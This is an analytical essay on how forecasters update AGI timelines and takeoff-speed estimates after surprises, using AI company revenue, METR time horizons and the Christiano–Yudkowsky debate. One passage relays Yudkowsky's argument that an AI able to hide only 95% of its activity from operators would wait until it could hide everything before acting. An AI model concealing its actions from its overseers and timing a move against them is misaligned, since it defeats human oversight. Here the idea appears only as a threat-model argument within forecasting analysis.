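After an upward surprise, a forecaster has to work out whether AI progress jumped ahead once or will continue at a faster pace. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the current pace, and a new model delivers six months of progress in three months. If this is a one-time jump, the milestone will arrive three months earlier than expected. If the pace has permanently doubled, it will arrive two years earlier.

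Anthropic faced this question with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's models had improved steadily for two years on the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. With Mythos, the company then made about six months of progress in three months. Over the next two months, Anthropic developed Mythos 5, and progress seemed to return to the old rate, even though staff were already using Mythos in their research. Wiblin concluded that a one-time jump was the better explanation. Anthropic had apparently trained a new model from scratch, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessors, earlier than past trends suggested it would.

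He admitted that two data points couldn't settle it, and a rough calculation supports him. After two more months, we should expect two further months of progress at the old pace if there was a one-time jump, and four if the pace has doubled. If the measurement has a standard deviation of two months of progress, measuring two months is only about 1.6 times as likely after a one-time jump as under a doubled pace, which would raise the probability of a one-time jump from 50% to 62%. Six months at the old pace would raise it from 50% to about 99%.

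A forecaster can also ask whether the cause of a surprise can happen again. In his January review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) gave the example of thinking time. Companies could let models think for a minute instead of answering almost at once. But there weren't enough chips in the world to give them 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions, so he expected the gain to be largely a one-off.

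However, a series of one-time gains can add up to a steady trend, so it is not enough to ask whether a particular gain can be repeated. Wiblin describes how companies put much more computing power first into training models to predict the next word, then into training them on human feedback, and then into thinking time and reasoning. Each method eventually gave diminishing returns, and each time the companies found another. A forecaster who correctly judged each gain to be temporary, and predicted a slowdown each time, would have been wrong about the trend.

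Wiblin thinks companies will train a new largest-ever model every year or two, with a similar jump each time. If each jump adds three months of progress, the average pace rises by 12.5% to 25%. A milestone four years away would then arrive roughly five to ten months sooner, unless the old trend already included such jumps.

Later evidence made a single jump look like a less adequate explanation of Anthropic's progress. A jump worth three extra months of progress would speed up a year's progress by a factor of only 1.25, whereas METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic in November. METR and Anthropic may not be measuring quite the same thing, but Anthropic seems to have had either several jumps or a lasting increase in pace. Wiblin had warned in July that nobody should be especially shocked if Anthropic's next release showed progress speeding up again.

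### The swing towards later dates in 2025

Timelines became shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then longer in the second half of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast date for strong general AI was July 2031 at the start of 2025. Wiblin reports that the forecast had moved to November 2033 about a year later, a delay of 28 months.

The passing of time explains little of this shift. Suppose the forecasters had given general AI a 3% chance of arriving in 2025 and about a 5% chance in each year around 2031. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, reaching the end of 2025 without general AI would have delayed their median by less than four months. The rest of the shift came from how they interpreted the year's evidence.

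Many people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also become good at messier tasks. The most important evidence was that these models got much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this lengthened his timelines, because such a transfer had been one plausible route to very rapid progress. This is a real case of the quiet year in the breakthrough example, and it justified moving forecasts somewhat later.

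Other evidence suggested that the recent gains would be hard to repeat. Wiblin thought more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking. He also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that this kind of reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict text. But Wiblin wasn't confident in the argument, because companies had always found something else to scale up.

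A delay of 28 months looks too large, because GPT-5 had been on trend and the evidence about transfer to messy tasks could only remove one of several routes to early general AI. Work by Augenblick and colleagues suggests that people overreact in this way when they make long-range forecasts from weak signals, although a single swing on one website can't confirm that.

The mood then reversed faster than it had changed before. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin recorded his explanation of the pessimism in late January, and in July he said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

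### Wiblin's updates in 2026

Wiblin's second review, from July 2026, lists the evidence that had arrived since then and how each item affected him. Five items pointed to general AI arriving sooner:

- AI agents had become very useful about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown even faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work.
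- Mythos had brought some capabilities forward by three months.
- Longer thinking turned out to cost less than he had believed.

An original mathematical result by an OpenAI model left him unsure, and METR's time horizon had grown as he expected. Only AI's continuing weakness at messy real-world tasks made him expect later dates. Overall, he moved his timeline about one year earlier. In January, he would have been shocked to see full automation of AI research in 2027 but could imagine it in 2028 with some surprising breakthroughs. He thought it would start to become plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028 if current trends merely continued.

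The five items on one side overlap a good deal, so they support a change of more than a year less strongly than the five-to-one count suggests. Useful agents bring in revenue and speed up Anthropic's research, so the first three items partly reflect a single improvement in coding models. A reader of *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* warns that someone who keeps updating on evidence that isn't independent can overshoot, and should then undo some of the change.

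The item about thinking costs also partly corrected an earlier mistake. In January, Wiblin had argued that AI was becoming uneconomical because it needed ever more thinking time. Redwood Research then found that, on METR's tasks, AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labour as the tasks got longer. Correcting the mistake shortened his timeline without any new progress in AI. The finding also suggests another possible one-time jump. A company could spend 30 times as much on AI thinking for an important task and still pay no more than it would for a person, although the extra thinking might not help much.

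Revenue is the clearest case of recent growth that can't continue at the same rate. In the five and a half months before the review, Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028. The growth was still evidence that customers found the models valuable, but a forecaster should count it as a large gain and expect the rate to fall.

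The evidence for later dates is weaker than it looks, for the same reason that plateaus are hard to see. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café can't cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The AI was clearly a poor manager, but most new cafés run by people fail too, and Wiblin thinks AI has improved on such tasks from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He doesn't know whether the gap between messy and tidy tasks is growing or shrinking, and a few struggling businesses aren't enough evidence to settle it.

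For some experts, the upward surprise had built up over several years. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he held in 2021. He also thought there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon. Anyone who had relied on such signs to rule out early dates would have to raise their probability for those dates once the signs were gone.

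### Greenblatt's second surprise

Greenblatt's 2026 revision depended on more than one surprise. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did better than he expected. Writing for Redwood Research, he says this alone changed his views little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. But then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, even though the earlier models had already raised them. In February and March he roughly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, which more than reversed his cut of the previous August.

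A second surprise can change a forecast more than the first, even when both are equally strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that he is underestimating the pace of progress. Each new model has a 60% chance of beating his expectations if he is underestimating it and a 20% chance if he isn't, so each model that beats them is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first such model raises the 10% to 25%, an increase of 15 percentage points, and the second raises it to 50%, an increase of 25 points.

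He also wrote software to coordinate several AI agents, and with it models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large programming projects. These tasks took little effort or money to check and needed few new ideas. He estimated that the models' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on such tasks as on METR's, while he had expected it to be only about 4 times as long. At 2025's pace of one doubling every three and a half months, that fivefold difference equals about eight months of progress.

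He also saw reasons for caution in the same experiments. On a hard problem in AI research, the models made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at coming up with good ideas and choosing among them. He thinks their judgment is improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. Most AI research needs either judgment or expensive experiments, which is partly why his probability for the end of 2028 stayed below 30%.

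He had also expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought higher spending and easy improvements in reinforcement learning had made 2025 unusually fast. By March he expected 2026 to be faster. He still believed in those temporary factors, but gave them less weight and expected a large increase in the computing power used for training.

In a footnote he describes another asymmetry, by which even unsurprising news can shorten a timeline. He had been unsure when AI progress on long tasks would start to accelerate, with each doubling of task length easier than the last. On easily checked software tasks, this happened somewhat earlier than his median estimate. He says his timelines would have shortened even if it had happened exactly at his median, because much of their length came from the chance that one of many factors would turn out very slow.

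Suppose full automation requires two steps, one after the other, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each step is 2 years, but the median for both together is 7, because there is more than a 50% chance that at least one takes 6. If a forecaster then learns that the first step will take 2 years, its median, the total will be 3, 4 or 8 years, so the median falls from 7 years to 4.

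This doesn't break conservation of expected evidence, which applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. Before the news, the average total was 6 years. It would become 4, 5 or 9 years depending on what the forecaster learned about the first step, and those three figures average 6. The median, however, can be expected to move earlier, because two of the three possible findings would bring it forward by at least three years and the third would delay it by only one.

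An unsurprising result can therefore move a forecast either later or earlier. Early dates become less likely if they depended on a breakthrough that did not happen, and late dates become less likely if they depended on an obstacle and there is evidence that it is no worse than expected.

Finally, one can check whether Greenblatt's reversals were suspiciously large. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's beliefs must on average move only as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p). Someone who starts at 25% should therefore expect a total movement of

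0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19

by the time the answer is known. Going from 25% to 15% and then to just under 30% uses about 0.03, or a sixth of that. Greenblatt may have reacted too strongly in August 2025, but the swing is well within what a rational forecaster could expect. Someone who went back and forth between 20% and 40% every three months for five years would have a total of 0.8, when no starting probability allows an expected total above 0.25.

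## What unsurprising years say about takeoff speed

Nobody has yet observed an AI takeoff, so forecasters have to judge its likely speed from what happens beforehand. An unsurprising year, in which AI becomes steadily more useful but growth doesn't explode, is a little evidence against a fast takeoff. If takeoff is going to be slow, there should be many such years, whereas a fast takeoff could have brought explosive growth in any of them.

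### What slow and fast mean

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of about 2.8% a year, while doubling in four years requires 19%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the terms differently in *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. Many takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

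Christiano first thought that a one-year doubling of output with no earlier four-year doubling would be more abrupt than anything in history. He withdrew this claim after a reader pointed to a set of estimates of past output with two comparable accelerations, both around the agricultural revolution. He doubted the numbers, but accepted that his threshold wasn't as extreme as he had believed.

The opposite view is that little has to change before a sudden rise. In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He did not expect people to live through a period of 3,000% annual growth, and he was confident that the economy would not double in four years first.

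In practice, a slow takeoff gives people more warning than a fast one. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before AI reaches its most dangerous level, so researchers can test weaker systems and governments can react. In a fast takeoff, most people may still believe that the most dangerous AI is decades away when it arrives.

### Why the two sides expect different things

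Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. The effects should therefore build up over several years.

Yudkowsky agreed that there is always some earlier, weaker system, but thought we could learn very little from this. The first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any useful power. He denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength.

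He also thought circumstances often impose thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting. Using AI to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save almost no time, because most of the delay comes from approval and production. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the technology works. In all these cases, AI could improve steadily for years with little effect on economic output.

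Much of the debate concerned the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees' brains are very similar to ours, but they have far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so it could easily miss a small change that would have made them much better at it. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and should find such changes early. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability. Christiano's explanation weakens the comparison a good deal, and I think the comparison now shows only that sudden gains are possible.

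The Astral Codex Ten summary gives a hypothetical example of how steady progress could feel sudden. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the only visible result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Someone who expects this can go through many unremarkable years without becoming less worried, so it is unclear what would count as evidence against their view.

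### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed an answer. His argument has five premises:

1. Both sides mostly agree that growth will eventually be explosive. They disagree about how large AI's economic impact will be before that.
2. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, and automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of the trend.
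3. If takeoff is fast, they will earn less than that. The figure could be anywhere from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might manage, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow scenario.
4. Within that range, every tenfold step is equally likely to be the one in which the explosion comes.
5. AI revenue has already passed some of those steps without an explosion. Christiano guessed that it would be around $1 billion in 2023.

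From $10 million to $10 trillion is six tenfold steps. If takeoff is slow, revenue is certain to pass them all. If it is fast, the chance of getting through a given number of them without an explosion is the share of steps that remain. So

likelihood ratio for slow over fast = total steps / steps remaining

At $1 billion, two of the six steps have passed and four remain, so the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. At $100 billion, only two remain, so the ratio is 6/2, or 3.

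Christiano was also willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which is more favorable to fast takeoff. That would be most of the world economy, whose output last year was $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The range then has seven steps, and the ratio at $100 billion falls to 7/3.

We can redo the sum with unaudited figures for 2026. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October shows revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) for the six months to June (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*). Mint puts revenue for the first nine months at $33 billion, so Anthropic earned about as much from July to September as in the first half, an annual rate of roughly $67 billion. Unnamed sources put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year in September, which brings the total to around $135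 billion a year.

| AI revenue reached without an explosion | Ratio for slow takeoff, range up to $10tn | Ratio for slow takeoff, range up to $100tn |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10bn | 2 | 1.75 |
| $33bn (Anthropic alone, nine months of 2026) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| $100bn | 3 | 2.3 |
| $135bn (Anthropic and OpenAI, annual rate) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1tn | 6 | 3.5 |

The total leaves out Google, Microsoft and many others, but doubling it to $270 billion would raise the ratio only from 3.2 to 3.8. Christiano himself noted that revenue depends on unimportant accounting details, such as whether a transaction happens within one company or between two, and that spending on AI might be a better measure.

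On these assumptions, a forecaster who began with even odds should now give slow takeoff about a 76% chance. Most of that shift came before 2026. The leading companies' combined revenue was already about $30 billion at the end of 2025, so growth since then multiplied the odds on slow takeoff by only about 1.35. Someone who started 2026 at 50% would have moved to 57%.

### Alice and Bob

One might object that this test is unfair, because no year before the explosion could favour fast takeoff. Christiano accepts this and thinks it is unavoidable. Suppose Alice believes that the world will end at time 1, while Bob believes that it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. The longer the world survives, the less likely Bob's view becomes relative to Alice's. By time 1/2, the odds have shifted towards Alice's view by a factor of two.

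This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, because the world could have ended early, which would have proved Alice wrong. A fast takeoff would likewise be overwhelming evidence that takeoff is fast, though that evidence might come too late to be useful.

The calculation is less comforting about the near term, because the chance of an explosion in the next step can rise even as fast takeoff becomes less likely, as with the desk with eight drawers. At $10 million, someone with even odds on fast and slow takeoff gives an 8.3% chance that the next tenfold step will bring the explosion. At $100 billion, their probability of fast takeoff has halved to 25%, but only two steps remain in which it could happen, so the chance that it comes in the next one has risen to 12.5%.

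Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the same evidence favours the view that general AI is impossible, because people who hold that view also expected revenue to pass $1 billion without an explosion. Quiet years therefore support slow takeoff over fast takeoff, but not over no takeoff at all. Only the size of AI's impact can help decide between slow takeoff and none, and AI revenue so far is already evidence against sceptics who expected it to stay small.

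### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he never made. By fast takeoff, Byrnes means that general AI will transform everything less than two years after it is common knowledge how such AI can work. He thought no early form of general AI existed yet, and he didn't count large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as one. So his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money they would make, which was Christiano's question.

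Byrnes compared this with the law of conservation of energy. A physicist can use the law to predict the total energy of the decay products of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but needs other knowledge of nuclear physics to predict its half-life. It would be absurd to treat the law as implicitly predicting a half-life between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If the physicist got the half-life wrong, that would be no evidence against conservation of energy. Byrnes would likewise forecast the revenue of language models from what they can do and the size of the relevant markets, and a mistake there wouldn't count against fast takeoff.

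Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed can't be that isolated from the impact of earlier systems. If systems that Byrnes doesn't count as general AI transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff, and general AI in Byrnes's sense would matter much less. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the earlier systems to have a limited impact. Some level of revenue from those systems must count against that expectation, even if all the evidence comes as revenue grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

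Byrnes suggested that earlier AI might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car. That would be huge by ordinary standards, but it wouldn't change how people should think about general AI. Christiano asked where exactly he expected it to level off, and why its impact could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

Byrnes's best point was that passing $1 billion had never been in doubt. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Only a theory's controversial predictions test it, not the ones everyone shares. He admitted he was guessing what people would have found obvious at the time. Christiano didn't think it was obvious that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers, so he preferred to spread his probability over many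 possible limits.

Byrnes and Christiano didn't reach agreement. Byrnes accepted that people whom language models had surprised should change their views, but thought the revenue figure gave them no reason to change them further. If anything, he was surprised that it was so low. He still expected language models to end up assisting skilled people rather than replacing them, because he doubted that they could keep inventing new concepts and correcting their own inconsistencies without going wrong. He also said he could be totally wrong. Christiano said that if revenue kept growing, he would become more sceptical of any fundamental divide between language models and general AI.

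Revenue has since grown about a hundredfold, to $135 billion. Translation could easily account for $1 billion, but $135 billion is more than twice the size of the whole translation industry, so it is harder to maintain that everybody saw this coming. But Byrnes's comparison with the internet allows for far more revenue than that. If someone had always expected AI to earn at least $100 billion a year before any explosion, and had spread their prediction evenly over the two tenfold steps from there to $10 trillion, today's revenue would count against them by a factor of only 1.07, instead of 3.2. At $1 trillion the factor would be 2. Most of the disagreement is about where the range should begin, and few people wrote that down in advance.

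### How far a factor of two or three should move anyone

Greenblatt made a similar estimate in response to a later essay by Byrnes. He compared gradual progress with an extreme kind of fast takeoff, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent almost at once. People who expect such a takeoff make almost no prediction about the economic impact of earlier AI or investment in it, whereas people who expect gradual progress predict massive investment. Investment has been massive, and Greenblatt thinks this favours gradual progress by about 2 to 1.

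He added that this makes little difference to someone who was very confident. The table shows how their forecasts change with his ratio and with the 3.2 from Christiano's method.

| Chance of fast takeoff beforehand | After evidence of 2 to 1 against it | After evidence of 3.2 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 24% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% |

(One shouldn't multiply the two ratios together, because companies invest heavily partly on account of their growing revenue.)

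Greenblatt gives the extreme scenario a probability of about 3%. He defines it as a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there. A 2 to 1 update implies that he would have said roughly 6% without the evidence on investment. He gives a 10% chance to a less extreme surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

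In the 2023 discussion, one participant defended Yudkowsky along the same lines. If he began with a strong belief in fast takeoff, updating against it by a factor of four should still leave it as his leading hypothesis, and to others it would look as if he had ignored the evidence. Critics could fault him for starting out overconfident, but not for updating so little.

Christiano replied that in messy subjects a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so he thought even a couple of them every few years mattered. His own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation had risen from 25% to 50%, a factor of three in odds. He didn't mind if people still thought fast takeoff more likely, but he complained that they never said which observations would count against it.

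This seems right. The confident believer in the bottom row of the table has good reason to stay near 97%, but should also be able to say what would lower that estimate to 80%.

### Whether the real test has begun

A more serious objection is that the years so far provide little evidence about takeoff speed. One critic of Christiano argued in a later discussion that people who expected a fast takeoff always thought it would begin once AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself, and that few of them made strong predictions about progress before then. The critic found the smoothness of recent progress mildly surprising, but was still willing to bet at 2 to 1 that Christiano's four-year doubling wouldn't come first, because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value.

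If this is correct, the likelihood ratio for a smooth year is close to 1. Suppose steady progress up to the point where AI can do research has a 95% chance if takeoff will be slow and an 80% chance if it will be fast. Seeing steady progress for that whole period would then raise someone's probability of slow takeoff from 50% to only 54%, with the increase spread across all the years.

Christiano had already argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. There should then be a stage when AI speeds up research somewhat, and what happens during that stage is a test. Another participant in the later discussion found it hard to imagine growth suddenly exploding when AI went from doing 99.99% of his work to 100%.

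That stage may have started. Mint, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But the critic had already warned that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI research it does, and a 45-fold increase in code has clearly not produced a 45-fold increase in progress. Until AI makes a large difference to research, quiet years can rule out a fast takeoff that begins with weak systems, but they are little evidence about one that begins with strong systems.

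They also do little to confirm Christiano's own prediction, because the world economy has yet to grow noticeably faster.

### Short timelines leave little room for a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo thinks takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition, largely because he expects superintelligence soon. Once it exists, he expects world output to double in a year or less. For takeoff to be slow, weaker AI would have to spread through the economy and double world output before superintelligence arrives, and there isn't time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away. Recent progress has shortened his timelines and so made him more confident in a fast takeoff. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and at about 85% by Christiano's definition.

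The revenue figures support his claim about timing. If AI revenue tripled every year from $135 billion, it would reach about $3.6 trillion after three years, or 3% of today's world output. It would equal today's world output after about six years.

Christiano made a similar calculation in a comment on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. Four years before AI output reached 100, it was about 1 and the total was about 101, so the total almost doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling, and takeoff would barely count as slow, though other growth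 rates give different answers.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200 | 2.9 times | slow |
| 3 times | 100 | 2.0 times | borderline |
| 4 times | 50 | 1.5 times | fast |

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing faster than any of these rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. If AI output were still more than tripling each year by the time it rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast in this simple model. Each tenfold increase without an explosion is therefore evidence for slow takeoff, but such rapid revenue growth suggests that any build-up will be short.

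By the time he wrote the comment, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt change. He thought takeoff would be slower in reality than in the model because people and AI are partly complementary, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would alone make takeoff clearly slow. A reader replied that complementarity is negligible in practice. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while at tens or hundreds of billions the speed of takeoff would depend on how one valued speculative investments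 in AI.

The link between timelines and takeoff also works in the other direction. Kokotajlo says that Christiano and Cotra have sometimes reasoned that takeoff will be slow, that its beginnings aren't visible yet, and that general AI must therefore be a long way off. He starts from short timelines and concludes that takeoff will be fast. Both arguments rely on the same premise, that a slow takeoff ending soon would already be visible, and which one is more convincing depends on whether one has better evidence about timelines or about takeoff. (Kokotajlo also doubts that output is the right thing to measure, since people could lose the ability to prevent a disaster well before growth speeds up.)

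Because of this link, evidence for short timelines can cancel evidence for a slow takeoff. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that explosive growth will begin by 2031, and thinks takeoff has an 85% chance of being fast if it does and a 40% chance if growth explodes later. Over the next year, AI's abilities improve at a pace that is twice as likely if explosive growth begins by 2031 as it is if explosive growth begins later. Revenue also rises from $30 billion to $135 billion without explosive growth, which favours slow takeoff by 1.35 to 1.

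| | Before the year | After the progress in abilities | After the revenue as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth by 2031 | 30% | 46% | 43% |
| Fast takeoff | 54% | 61% | 54% |

The progress in abilities raises the forecaster's probability of both an early explosion and a fast takeoff. The revenue then lowers the probability of a fast takeoff, which slightly lowers that of an early explosion. At the end of the year, the forecaster still puts a fast takeoff at 54%, but thinks explosive growth is much more likely to begin by 2031.

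## How an unchanged forecast can fit both a fast and a slow future

As the last example shows, one part of a forecast can stay the same while another moves. People who say their forecast hasn't changed can therefore mean several things, and each implies something different about the past year.

### The same date, the same wait or the same split

An unchanged forecast may mean one that still gives the same date. Someone who a year ago expected full automation of AI research at the end of 2032, and still does, now has a year less to wait. They must therefore think that AI made about a year's worth of progress. How much evidence they need to keep the same date depends on their forecast. Anna's median would slip by only about a month after a year with no news, so ordinary progress is enough to keep it there. Ben's would slip by more than two years, so if he keeps his date, he must have seen something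 that made early arrival more likely or very late arrival less likely.

They may instead mean that the wait is unchanged, so that general AI was eight years away last January and is still eight years away now. This makes sense if general AI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. Otherwise, either general AI got no closer during the year, or the forecaster found there was more left to do than they had thought.

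A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* is suspicious of forecasts that stay the same distance away as the years pass. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away, and the commenter suspects that the heads of technology companies move their AI predictions in the same way. How suspicious this should look depends heavily on the length of the forecast. If "a year away" means an even chance within the year, the chance of ten such forecasts in a row failing is about one in a thousand. But if someone says general AI is eight years away because they give it an 8.3% chance each year, there is a 42% chance that it won't arrive in the next ten years, and they would then still be right to say it is eight years away.

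Finally, they may mean that their probabilities for fast and slow futures haven't changed, which implies that the year's results were about equally likely in both. These probabilities and the forecast date can change independently. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead updated their forecasts in August 2026, their dates became only slightly earlier, but very fast takeoffs became less likely in their model. They had added the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms.

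A median can also hide a large change in the split, as in this invented forecast.

| Arrival of full automation | Before the year | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 40% |
| 2030 to 2033, spread evenly | 40% | 20% |
| 2034 or later | 30% | 40% |

The median is the end of 2031 in both columns. But the forecaster has halved the probability of arrival in the years around it, and now considers arrival before 2030 twice as likely as arrival from 2030 to 2033.

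Forecasts of takeoff speed can be just as broad. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time from AI that can do nine-tenths of knowledge work jobs to AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine-tenths of fields. It gives a 25% chance of less than a year, a 50% chance of less than four years, and a 75% chance of less than ten. Someone could hold this forecast unchanged for years while thinking a takeoff of less than a year is as likely as one of ten years or more.

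### Paths that look alike for a year

One writer in an older LessWrong discussion said the previous two years had gone about as expected for people at leading AI companies who thought general AI would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. The writer added that Cotra and Christiano, who had 30-year timelines at the time, had also predicted those years correctly.

Forecasts for the distant future can differ this much without disagreeing about the next year or two. Suppose that METR's time horizon has just doubled in a period that fits a four-month trend, and consider three ways it might continue. On the steady path, every doubling takes four months. On the accelerating path, the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. On the slowing path, each takes 10% more. The time needed for n doublings on the accelerating path is

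4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

which never exceeds 40 months, however large n becomes.

| Doublings after | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 4.9 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 6.7 | 9.0 | about 22 |

If the horizon starts at 16 hours, after one year it will be about 108 hours on the slowing path, 128 on the steady path and 167 on the accelerating path. The highest is only about 1.5 times the lowest, whereas the top of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 6.5 times the bottom. After two years, the horizon on the accelerating path is also 6.5 times the horizon on the steady path, and after three years the gap is far larger.

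A forecaster can tell the paths apart sooner if the measurements are more precise. Suppose the horizon follows the steady path exactly, and each year's count of doublings has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier model of learning the rate. The first year's data then favour the steady path over the accelerating one by a factor of only 1.1. After two years the factor is about 70, because the accelerating path has more than five doublings in the second year. But if the standard deviation is 2, the factor after two years is only 2. METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models precisely in 2026, so a standard deviation of 2 may be closer to the truth than 0.8.

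A slowdown is harder to rule out. Even with the better measurements, two years of progress exactly on the steady path would favour that path over the slowing one by a factor of only 1.8, and three years by a factor of about 5. A slowdown might also begin later than that. According to Wiblin, the world's available computing power is tripling every year, but the number of machines that print the chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones and games. By 2030 they are on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory manufactured, and he thinks it's reasonable to expect progress to slow after that unless something new turns up. If progress is steady until 2030 and then slows, no measurement of the trend before 2030 could distinguish it from progress that stays steady.

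For similar reasons, ryan_greenblatt was reluctant to extend METR's trend four years ahead from August 2025. He expected growth in computing power to start slowing near the end of that period, but also thought that doublings might become much faster as AI became more general. The first would make progress slower than the trend and the second would make it faster, so keeping to the trend was a compromise.

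People disagree about whether an accelerating path makes sense. AI Futures Project argues that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, which requires ever-faster doublings. A physicist who commented on the model objected that nobody can spend more than a career on a task. He estimated that the longest human task takes about ten years of work, after allowing for time spent on other things, so an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. Chess programs passed human players long ago and have kept improving at about the same rate as before.

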